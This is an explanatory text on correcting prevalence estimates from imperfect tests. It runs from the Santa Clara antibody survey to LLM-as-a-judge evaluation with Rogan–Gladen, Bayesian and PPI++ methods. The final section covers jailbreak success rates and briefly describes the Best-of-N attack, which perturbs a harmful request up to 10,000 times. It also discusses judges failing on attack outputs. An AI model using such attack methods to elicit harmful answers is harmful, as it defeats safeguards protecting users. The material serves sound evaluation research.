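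The rapid test kit was new, so the team had to estimate its accuracy from small samples. The manufacturer had reported 369 negative results from 371 blood samples taken before the pandemic. The team tested 30 more such samples, and all were negative. In total, 399 of 401 samples tested negative, a specificity of 99.5% (95% interval 98.3% to 99.9%). In the sensitivity tests, the kit detected 78 of the manufacturer's 85 confirmed cases but only 25 of Stanford's 37.

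White women were over-represented among the volunteers, so the team reweighted the results to match the county by sex, ethnicity and postcode. This nearly doubled the rate, to 2.8%. The team then corrected for test errors under three assumptions about the kit's accuracy, and estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. That was 48,000 to 81,000 people, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. These estimates implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected, while estimates from places with outbreaks ranged from 0.5% to 1%.

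### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Positive results come from infected people whom the test detects and uninfected people whom it wrongly marks as positive. If a share π of the population is infected, the expected rate of positive results, r, is

r = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with π gives the earlier formula for a judge's reported rate:

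r = (1 − specificity) + π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The last bracket is Youden's J. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by J gives the true rate:

π = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. In the invented example, the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97.5%, and the measured rate was 6%. The estimator gives (0.06 − 0.025) / 0.875 = 0.04, which matches the true rate of 4%.

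The next table applies it to the raw Santa Clara rate of 50 in 3,330, with a sensitivity of 82.8% (the team's later estimate).

| Assumed specificity | Expected false positives if nobody is infected | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 33 | 0.6% |
| 98.5% | 50 | 0.0% |
| 98.3% | 57 | −0.2% |

At a specificity of 98.5%, which was inside the team's own confidence interval, the test would be expected to produce all 50 positives even if no one in the county had been infected. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 99.5%, raising the sensitivity from 67.6% (Stanford's samples) to 91.8% (the manufacturer's) only lowers the corrected rate from 1.5% to 1.1%.

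The manufacturer's count later turned out to be 368 of 371, not 369. If those 371 samples were the only evidence on specificity, that difference of one sample would lower the corrected rate from 1.17% to 0.85%.

Bendavid and colleagues warned that a specificity below 97.9% would bring their weighted estimate below 1%, with an interval that included zero. A Johns Hopkins review, also titled *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, concluded that the data did not support the paper's claim of 50 to 85 infections per confirmed case.

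### Why a larger survey would not have helped

The corrected rate inherits random error from three samples: the people surveyed (D of them), the known positives used to measure sensitivity (M) and the known negatives used to measure specificity (N). Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, a reanalysis whose authors include two from the original survey, give a formula that simplifies to

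SE² = [ r(1 − r)/D + π² × sens(1 − sens)/M + (1 − π)² × spec(1 − spec)/N ] / J²

The weights explain the table above. When π is about 1%, the formula multiplies the variance of the sensitivity by about 0.0001 and the variance of the specificity by about 0.98. Here are the contributions of each sample to the standard error of the unweighted Santa Clara estimate, in percentage points:

| Source of error | With 371 known negatives | With 3,324 known negatives |
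|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Sensitivity | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With 371 known negatives, testing all 1.9 million residents of the county would have reduced the standard error only from 0.62 to 0.56.

The first version of the survey seems to have left most of this out. Its interval after combining the two sets of accuracy data was 2.0% to 3.5%. With the same inputs, the formula above gives roughly 1.6% to 3.9%, or 0.8% to 4.7% if one also allows for similar results within households.

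The formula is an approximation, and it works poorly when there are only two or three false positives. In simulations with 371 known negatives, Cai and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from this approach contained the true rate as little as 89% of the time. Their exact method, which tests every combination of error rates compatible with the data, gave an interval of 0% to 2.1% for the unweighted rate.

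### Gelman and Carpenter's model

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, treat the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity as three unknowns and estimate them together:

50 ~ Binomial(3,330, r), with r given by the first equation above

399 ~ Binomial(401, specificity)

103 ~ Binomial(122, sensitivity)

Before the data are included, each of the three unknowns is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of them, each with a probability proportional to how well it fits all three lines. Draws with a specificity of 99.8% have a true rate of about 1.6%, and draws with a specificity of 98.6% have a true rate near zero. The spread of true rates across the draws therefore includes the uncertainty about the test, and none of the rates can be negative. The 95% interval for the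 true rate was 0% to 1.8%.

This interval applies to the people tested, not to the county. Gelman and Carpenter also show how to adjust for age, sex, ethnicity and postcode, but they note that these adjustments cannot remove the bias from people choosing to take part without strong assumptions. People who suspected they had been ill had more reason to volunteer.

### Pooling thirteen specificity studies

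In a revision dated 27 April, Bendavid and colleagues collected 13 sets of known-negative samples, in which 3,308 of 3,324 samples tested negative. The specificity was still 99.5%, but its interval was narrower (99.2% to 99.7%). Their unweighted estimate was 1.2% (0.7% to 1.8%), and the weighted one was 2.8% (1.3% to 4.7%). The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), reported almost the same estimates.

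Pooling the 13 sets assumes that the kit has the same specificity in all of them, but the counts make that hard to believe. Seven sets had no false positives in 2,412 samples. The other six had 16 in 912, or 1.8%, which is higher than the survey's raw positive rate. Sorting the sets by their results exaggerates the contrast, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The largest set had no false positives in 1,102 samples, which would happen about one time in 200 at the pooled error rate. A formal test by the statistician Will Fithian found the data incompatible with a constant specificity. When Fithian allowed specificity to vary, the survey's results were compatible with a true rate of zero.

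Gelman and Carpenter use partial pooling, as HiBayES does, to let specificity vary between the 13 studies and the Santa Clara survey. They model sensitivity the same way, but with only three studies. The result depends heavily on how much variation between studies the prior allows.

| Assumption about variation between studies | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| None (Bendavid and colleagues' revision) | 0.7% to 1.8% |
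| Small (prior scale 0.3) | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Possibly large (prior scale 1) | 0% to 16% |

The 16% looks absurd when only 1.5% of people tested positive. It arises because three studies are too few to rule out that the kit missed nearly all infections in this survey. Gelman and Carpenter considered that unrealistic and chose the tighter prior, under which a new study's sensitivity would typically be between 78% and 87%. This is a judgement about antibody tests that three studies could not have established. Full pooling also involves a judgement, though a less visible one, that the variation between studies is exactly zero.

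There are good reasons to think the true rate was well above zero. Cai and colleagues argue that some of the "false positives" came from patients during the pandemic who may have been infected, and others from people with a rare blood abnormality. The survey's own symptom data are perhaps better evidence. Only 188 participants (6%) had lost their sense of smell in the previous two months, but they accounted for about 21 of the 50 positives, where about three would be expected if the results were unrelated to infection. Other viruses can also affect smell, and the kit might react to those, but false positives alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Gelman and Carpenter suggest adding individual symptom data to the model for this reason. They concluded that the survey's numbers fit both the original claims and a rate near zero, so they are not strong evidence for either.

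### The same arithmetic for rare misbehaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of transcripts and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In 10,000 transcripts:

| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 50 | 45 |
| No misbehaviour | 9,950 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 244 |

The judge flags 2.4% of transcripts, nearly five times the true rate, and only 18% of its flags are correct. If the specificity is 98%, the correction recovers the true rate: (0.0244 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.5%. If the evaluator assumes 98% but the actual specificity is 97.5%, the corrected rate is 1.1%. If the actual specificity is 98.5%, the corrected rate under the same assumption is slightly negative.

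Measuring specificity well enough takes a lot of labelling. With 500 harmless transcripts labelled by people, the uncertainty about specificity alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.7 points, which is larger than the rate itself. Reducing that to about 0.1 points takes some 20,000. (The next section deals with full confidence intervals for corrected judge scores.)

A judge can agree with people on most outputs and still be useless for this purpose. In a pilot with 54 outputs, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that a small judge agreed with the human safety-risk labels 72% of the time but identified none of the 11 outputs that people had labelled as risks. Giving every output the majority label would have produced 80% agreement.

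Comparing two models is easier than estimating the true rate for either. If the judge has the same error rates on both, the false positive rate cancels, and the difference in true rates is the difference in reported rates divided by J. *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests* (2020) makes the same point about infection rates in different groups, where uncertainty about the test acts as a systematic error, so the differences are better known than the rates. This fails when the judge is more accurate on one model's transcripts than on the other's, as in the earlier example of two equally well-behaved models.

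Retesting the positives is often the easiest remedy. Cai and colleagues recommend it for antibody surveys, and *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA*, a survey from August 2020, included a confirmatory test for a different antibody. In the example above, a second judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave about 40 true flags and 4 false ones. Two language models that read the same transcript with similar instructions are unlikely to make independent errors. But people could read all 244 flags, find the 45 real cases, and divide 45 by the judge's sensitivity to get 50. The judge's specificity would then no longer matter, and the remaining uncertainty would be how many real cases it missed.

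### MagicSchool's false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a live product from MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The company used 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, excessive praise or a response that breaks off. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the company's judges had reported over six months and confirmed only 6% of them.

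The team made three changes. First, most judges now read each response up to five times and flag it only if every reading results in a "fail". Second, the team chose the underlying model separately for each judge. Third, it relaxed many of the scoring guides to require that a failure be unambiguous or dominate the response. For example, three phrases of praise in a short span used to be enough for a flag, but now even five are not enough unless the praise visibly displaces educational content.

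On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts, so specificity rose from roughly 92.4% to 99.9%. Even then, half the flags were wrong because confirmed failures made up less than 0.1% of verdicts.

The improvement in precision is too large to be an artefact, but the exact figures are uncertain. Rohlfs and colleagues tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases. They checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. Softer scoring guides also change what counts as a failure, and therefore what is being measured. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were truncated or malformed responses, which matter less for safety. Without the two judges that found them, precision after the changes was about 22%.

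Repeated readings probably removed fewer false alarms than the new scoring guides did. For three of the most critical judges, counting a flag only if it appeared in all three readings, instead of relying on one reading, cut flags by only about 40%. If the false alarms had been random, this would have removed far more of them, so most of them must have been errors that the judge repeats.

Requiring unanimity also lowers sensitivity. If a single reading catches a failure 90% of the time, five independent readings will all catch it only 59% of the time. If a single reading catches it half the time, that figure falls to 3%. To guard against this, the team built 570 synthetic examples of egregious failures, and the judges caught all of them after the changes.

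This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each judge had only 12 to 79 examples, and a judge that caught 73.5% of such failures would still catch 12 out of 12 one time in 40. The selection of examples is a bigger limitation, because the team dropped borderline cases and any on which people and model judges disagreed. The set therefore left out the failures that judges are most likely to miss. The team also rejected versions of the critical judges that missed any example, so a perfect score on the same examples is partly a result of selection. Rohlfs and colleagues therefore describe the test as a check that severe cases still fail, not as an estimate of sensitivity to failures in general.

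Either the judges missed some failures before the changes or the first check wrongly dismissed them, because at least 19 of the 43 failures confirmed later were not among the original 24. To find out how many they still miss, people would have to read responses that no judge flagged. If the judges now miss as many failures as they find, checking 1,000 unflagged verdicts would turn up fewer than one missed failure on average.

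## Chatbot Arena and MMLU-Pro: correcting an LLM judge with human labels

Evaluators who apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to a language-model judge first estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those two estimates. Other statisticians prefer a different correction, which usually gives narrower intervals but needs new human labels for every model.

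### The corrected rate and its interval

Suppose a judge marks 24% of 1,000 outputs positive. In a human-labelled sample of 100 true negatives and 100 true positives, it was right about 90 of the negatives and 80 of the positives. Specificity is therefore 0.90, sensitivity is 0.80 and Youden's J is 0.70. The corrected rate is

(0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.20

The variance has the same three terms as in the antibody survey:

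| Source of error | Term | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the 1,000 outputs | 0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000 = 0.000182 | 22% |
| Specificity | 0.80² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 = 0.000576 | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 0.20² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 100 = 0.000064 | 8% |

Dividing the total by J² gives a standard error of 4.1 points, so the corrected result is 20% plus or minus 8.0 points. The uncorrected result would be 24% plus or minus 2.6 points, an interval that excludes 20%. Judging an unlimited number of outputs would only reduce the 8.0 points to 7.1.

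This formula is unreliable when there are few labels. For example, if the judge classifies 20 out of 20 labelled negatives correctly, the estimated specificity is 100% and the formula assigns that estimate no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use an adjustment from veterinary epidemiology. It adds one right and one wrong verdict to each labelled class, and about two positives and two negatives to the judged outputs. It also shifts the centre of the interval slightly. In the example, the interval changes from 12.0–28.0% to 10.7–27.4%. In their simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 judged outputs, the adjusted intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, whereas for most true rates the uncorrected intervals almost never did.

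No adjustment can make up for a sample that is far too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Dividing the labels between the classes

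Since specificity supplies most of the variance here, it makes sense to label more true negatives. Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for the best split:

negatives / positives = (1 / judged rate − 1) × √[ (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity) ]

Their procedure starts with a small pilot, such as ten labelled outputs of each class, to get rough values for the right-hand side. In the example, the rule assigns 138 of the 200 labels to negatives and 62 to positives, which reduces the half-width from 8.0 to 7.4 points.

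This split can be awkward to achieve in practice because people do not know an output's class until they have labelled it. A random sample often does just as well. If 20% of outputs are positive, 200 random labels will include about 160 negatives and 40 positives, which also gives a half-width of 7.4 points. The rule is more useful when evaluators build a separate labelled set in advance and would otherwise make it half positive and half negative.

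Looking for positives only among the outputs that the judge has flagged makes the estimated sensitivity too high, because it leaves out the positives that the judge misses.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Lee and colleagues treated these votes as the truth and estimated how often each of six models won. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of answers. They then used a random 10% of the votes to measure the judge's errors and tested the correction on the other 90%, repeating this with 100 random splits.

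The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

That width matters when the aim is to rank the models. With three other judges, Lee and colleagues counted how often the estimates put all six models in the right order:

| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
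|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Correcting the judge with human labels helped when the judge's bias was large enough to rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, already ranked the models mostly correctly, and with few human labels the correction added more random error than the bias it removed.

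### Is the judge worth using?

An evaluator with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge. If people label 200 random outputs and find 20% positive, the 95% interval is plus or minus 5.5 points. This is narrower than the plus or minus 7.4 points from the corrected judge, even though the judge uses 1,000 extra outputs.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels, assuming judging is free and unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85.4% even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. By their formula, both must be about 95% when the true rate is 6%, and about 99% when it is 1%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another test of which answers people prefer, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

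For rare misbehaviour, a Rogan–Gladen correction based on labels from a random sample of outputs is usually less precise than the labels alone. It can still be worthwhile if the labels already exist from earlier work, because the evaluator can use them to correct the judge's results on new outputs without collecting more.

### Prediction-powered inference

Part of the problem is that the Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human-labelled sample only to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and leaves out how many positives people found in it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both. It takes the judge's positive rate on the unlabelled outputs and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones.

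Suppose people label 18% of a random sample of 200 outputs as positive, while the judge labels 22% of the same sample and 24% of another 1,000 outputs as positive. The judge's rate is 4 points too high on the human-labelled sample, so the prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is 24% − 4% = 20%.

The weakness of PPI is that a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by adding a weight, λ:

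estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's rate on labelled outputs)

The bracket shows whether the labelled sample happened to contain unusually few or many apparent positives. With λ = 0 the estimate is simply the human rate, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The best weight is

λ = covariance of human and judge labels / [ (1 + m/n) × variance of judge labels ]

where m is the number of labelled outputs and n the number of unlabelled ones. In the example λ is about 0.51, so the estimate is 18% + 0.51 × 2% = 19%. As the judge gets worse the covariance shrinks, λ approaches zero and the estimate falls back on the human labels. With large samples, PPI++ is therefore never less precise than the human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the method never treats predictions as the truth, so it stays valid even when the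 judge is badly wrong.

The table compares the methods for a true rate of 20%, the judge from the first example, 200 random labels and 1,000 other outputs:

| Method | 95% half-width (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.4 |
| Human labels alone | 5.5 |
| PPI | 5.5 |
| PPI++ | 4.4 |

To get 4.4 points from human labels alone, people would have to label about 310 outputs instead of 200. The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human and judge labels:

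effective number of labels = m / [ 1 − ρ² / (1 + m/n) ]

Here ρ² is 0.43. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, the level at which each human label is worth about 1.5 labels used without the judge. This threshold is hard to reach when the behaviour is rare. In the previous section's example, where 0.5% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, ρ² is 0.16 and each label is worth at most 1.2.

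*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that this order holds in general. For yes/no labels and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as any method of this kind can be, PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the three unless the judge is perfect. A maximum likelihood estimate that uses sensitivity and specificity, as Rogan–Gladen does, but fits all the data together is as precise as PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is therefore less precise because it leaves out information, not because it describes the judge by sensitivity and specificity.

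Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with three pairs of models, two judges and 10% of the votes as labels. PPI++ gave the narrowest 90% intervals, at 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But each labelled sample had only 41 to 49 votes, and the ordinary formula would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points from those votes alone. With J between 0.14 and 0.46, the judges seem to have added little or nothing.

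### When positives become more or less common

The precision of PPI++ depends on the share of positives in the labelled sample, so that share must match the share in the outputs being measured. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. Lee and colleagues object that evaluators often break this assumption by labelling one set of outputs in advance and then using it for months.

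The first example shows what can go wrong. The labelled sample there was half positive by design, and the judge marked 45% of it. If the true rate in the new outputs is 20%, the judge marks 24% of them, and the methods give:

| Method | Estimate of a true 20% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 20% |
| PPI | 29% |
| PPI++ | about 35% |

PPI++ does worst because it gives the most weight to the labelled sample's 50%. Rogan–Gladen is unaffected because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. In simulations, Lee and colleagues held the true rate at 50% and varied the share of positives in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. This biased PPI but not Rogan–Gladen.

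This advantage depends on the judge's error rates being determined only by the true label, and often they aren't. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant violations and 50% of subtle ones. If four fifths of an old model's violations are blatant, the judge's sensitivity is 86%. If a new model has learned to avoid blatant violations, and they make up only a fifth of its total, the sensitivity is 59%. The old sensitivity is therefore wrong for the new model, even though the definition of a violation hasn't changed. (The next section covers unfamiliar outputs from jailbreaks.) Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses.

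### Two models and one set of labels

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when evaluators reuse one model's labels for another. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced human labels, so the correct label was known for every question.

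Fiedler used a random third of the questions as the labelled sample and the rest as the test. That left about 430 labelled questions in mathematics and 239 in biology. The judges' J values were:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
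| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

In biology, Mistral Large was barely better than chance at judging Gemma 3's answers. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Family favouritism can't explain this gap, because Gemma 4 31B also accepted only 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers. Some of these rejections may not be mistakes. Fiedler instructed the judges to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key records only whether the final letter was right. A judge that follows the instructions and rejects a lucky guess is therefore marked wrong.

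On the biology test questions, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
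| PPI++, separate labels, twice as many | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The raw scores already had the wrong sign, and the correction with shared labels made the error much larger. The interval for the corrected difference is far from zero, so a reader would confidently conclude that the worse model was better. Gemma 4 31B led to the same mistake, with a corrected difference of −21.8 points.

Separate labels removed the confident error, but J was so low for Gemma 3 that the Rogan–Gladen interval was useless. PPI++ estimated the direction of the gap correctly but overestimated its size, and its interval excluded the true value in three of the four biology results across both judges. The random split is a likely cause. With such weak judges, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma 3's lead seems to have been larger on those than on the test questions. A different split might have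 given better or worse results for PPI++.

The mathematics results are more worrying in one respect, because nothing looked badly wrong before the correction. Both intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the models were almost tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. The shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with Mistral Large and 5.7 with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals for the corrected gap excluded zero. Even with about 430 labelled questions, the first interval for the difference in J was 0.27 wide, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the judge treats two models alike.

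### Why the error grows as 1/J

With shared labels, the specificity cancels and the correction divides the gap in the judge's scores by J, as in the previous section. For biology, this gives −12.7 / 0.38 ≈ −33, the result in the table.

Dividing by J restores a true gap that the judge has shrunk, but it also enlarges any part of the gap that exists because the judge treats the models differently. A spurious gap of 2 points becomes 2.2 points if J is 0.9, 4 points if it is 0.5 and 20 points if it is 0.1. Random error in the judged rates grows in the same way.

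Fiedler also derives the size of the bias. If the evaluator uses model B's labels to correct model A's rate,

bias = [ true rate_A × (sensitivity_A − sensitivity_B) − (1 − true rate_A) × (specificity_A − specificity_B) ] / J_B

For Gemma 3 in biology, the numerator is 0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047), or about −17 points. Dividing by 0.38 gives a predicted bias of −46 points. The actual error in the comparison was −38 points, and chance differences between the labelled and test questions could explain the 8-point gap.

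Switching to PPI++ does not avoid the problem if the models still share labels. To be unbiased for a model with a different true rate, PPI++ would need λ = 1/J, and Fiedler shows that it then becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula. PPI++ handles a weak judge well only when each model has its own labels, because λ can then shrink towards zero.

The correction may be inaccurate even when the judge's error rates are equal on average. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) considers a new version of an AI agent that solves mostly the same tasks as the old one. The difference in their scores comes entirely from the tasks that only one of them solves, so the measured improvement depends on the judge's J on those tasks. If J is 0.7 overall but 0.4 on those tasks, a true improvement of 5 points is measured as 2, and the correction raises it only to 2.9.

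Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, both with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. If people can label a random sample of each model's outputs, PPI++ is the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is for cases where the share of positives has changed and new labels are unavailable, and it requires some evidence that the judge's errors have stayed the same. The obvious way to get that evidence is to label a small sample of the new model's outputs, but those labels would also make it possible to use PPI++ instead.

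### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labelers make mistakes, the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity measure its agreement with them, not its accuracy.

In the first example, suppose the labellers are wrong about 5% of positives and 5% of negatives, independently of the judge. In a large random sample, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 68% instead of 80%, and its specificity 89% instead of 90%. The corrected rate would be 23% instead of 20%, because the labellers would mark 23% of outputs positive. If the labellers' error rates are known, one can correct for them in the same way as for the judge's. This requires the labellers' mistakes to be independent of the judge's among outputs with the same true label, which is doubtful when the same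 confusing outputs mislead both.

### What a judge can establish without labels

Without human labels, the judge's rates are compatible with many different true rates. Suppose a judge marks 24% of model A's outputs positive and 31% of model B's, and has the same error rates on both.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate, A | True rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 24% | 31% |
| 100% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
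| 40% | 100% | 60% | 78% |

More data would not narrow this down, but B is higher in every row. The gap in the judge's rates is J times the true gap, so the order is right as long as J is positive. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for yes/no scores. It also shows that the order can be recovered if each judge is inconsistent only when scoring itself, provided there are at least two judges and four tested models.

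If the judge's error rates are the same for all models and J is positive, its false positive rate cannot exceed the lowest rate at which it marks any model's outputs. For example, a judge that marks 2% of one model's outputs must then have a specificity of at least 98%.

All of this depends on the judge treating the models alike, and in Fiedler's biology case it did not. Both judges ranked Qwen above Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 was better, so comparing the judges with each other would not have revealed the error.

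Scales with three or more levels are worse. Vossler and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data and a perfectly consistent judge, the order of the models may be impossible to determine. For example, suppose a judge gives these scores:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 |
| Model B | 20% | 45% | 35% | 2.15 |

If the judge is always right, B is better. But suppose the judge gives a 2 to half of the outputs that deserve a 1, and is otherwise right. Then the true shares of 1s, 2s and 3s are 20%, 60% and 20% for A, and 40%, 25% and 35% for B. The true averages are 2.00 for A and 1.95 for B, so A is better. We cannot tell from the scores alone which kind of judge produced them.

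Vossler and colleagues respond with a Bayesian method. The evaluator repeats the analysis under looser assumptions about the judge's consistency to see whether the ranking changes. They tested it on 19 models with two fairly weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. On GPQA, the method's nominal 95% intervals for the models' ranks contained the true rank 85% of the time, compared with 72% for intervals calculated as if the judges' scores were accurate. On Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems scored on three levels, the method's intervals contained the true rank only 56% of the time under the assumption that the judges were consistent, 72% under a looser assumption and 90% under a very loose one.

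## Jailbreak success rates: judges used on unfamiliar outputs

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Researchers compare jailbreaks, and models' resistance to them, by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A judge nearly always decides which answers count as harmful. The corrections in the previous section assume that the judge makes the same errors on new outputs as on the labelled ones. That assumption is risky here because attacks often produce unusual text, such as garbled passages, hedged half-refusals and off-topic answers.

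Early studies often counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, introduced an automated judge. According to Gao (2026) in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, it showed that many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", meaning that the model did not refuse but its answer had little real content. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark, includes 510 harmful requests and a classifier to score the answers. The classifier agreed with people on 93.2% of about 600 outputs, compared with 69.9% for a method that mainly looked for refusals.

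### Near-chance accuracy

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether such judges still work on the outputs of real attacks. It used 100 randomly chosen HarmBench requests, four open-weight models ranging in size from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B, and five attacks. The simplest attack was to send the plain request repeatedly. Best-of-N (BoN), the attack that matters most below, makes small random changes to the request and tries up to 10,000 times.

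People scored the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The team compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, on 2,746 answers. Half of the answers were harmful, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time.

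Changing the judges' thresholds did not help much. For Llama's answers, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* mostly gives the number of human labels as 6,642 but once gives 6,442. The larger number matches the abstract on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, and it is the sum of the 2,370 answers the team labelled and the 4,272 that hired annotators labelled. The paper describes 1,437 labels as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but the percentages are almost certainly swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also reports that the number of answers falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, which fits a harmless majority.

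### What the selection did

The team first ran a StrongREJECT judge on every answer, then had people label only the answers it marked harmful rather than a random sample. It did this because most attempts fail, and people labeling a random sample would have spent nearly all their time reading refusals. But selecting answers this way can make a good judge look useless.

Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Two judges each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows the second judge's results on all outputs and on those the first judge flagged.

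| | Outputs | Flagged by second judge | Second judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| All harmless | 9,000 | 450 | 95% |
| Harmful, flagged by first judge | 900 | 850 | 94% |
| Harmless, flagged by first judge | 450 | 360 | 20% |

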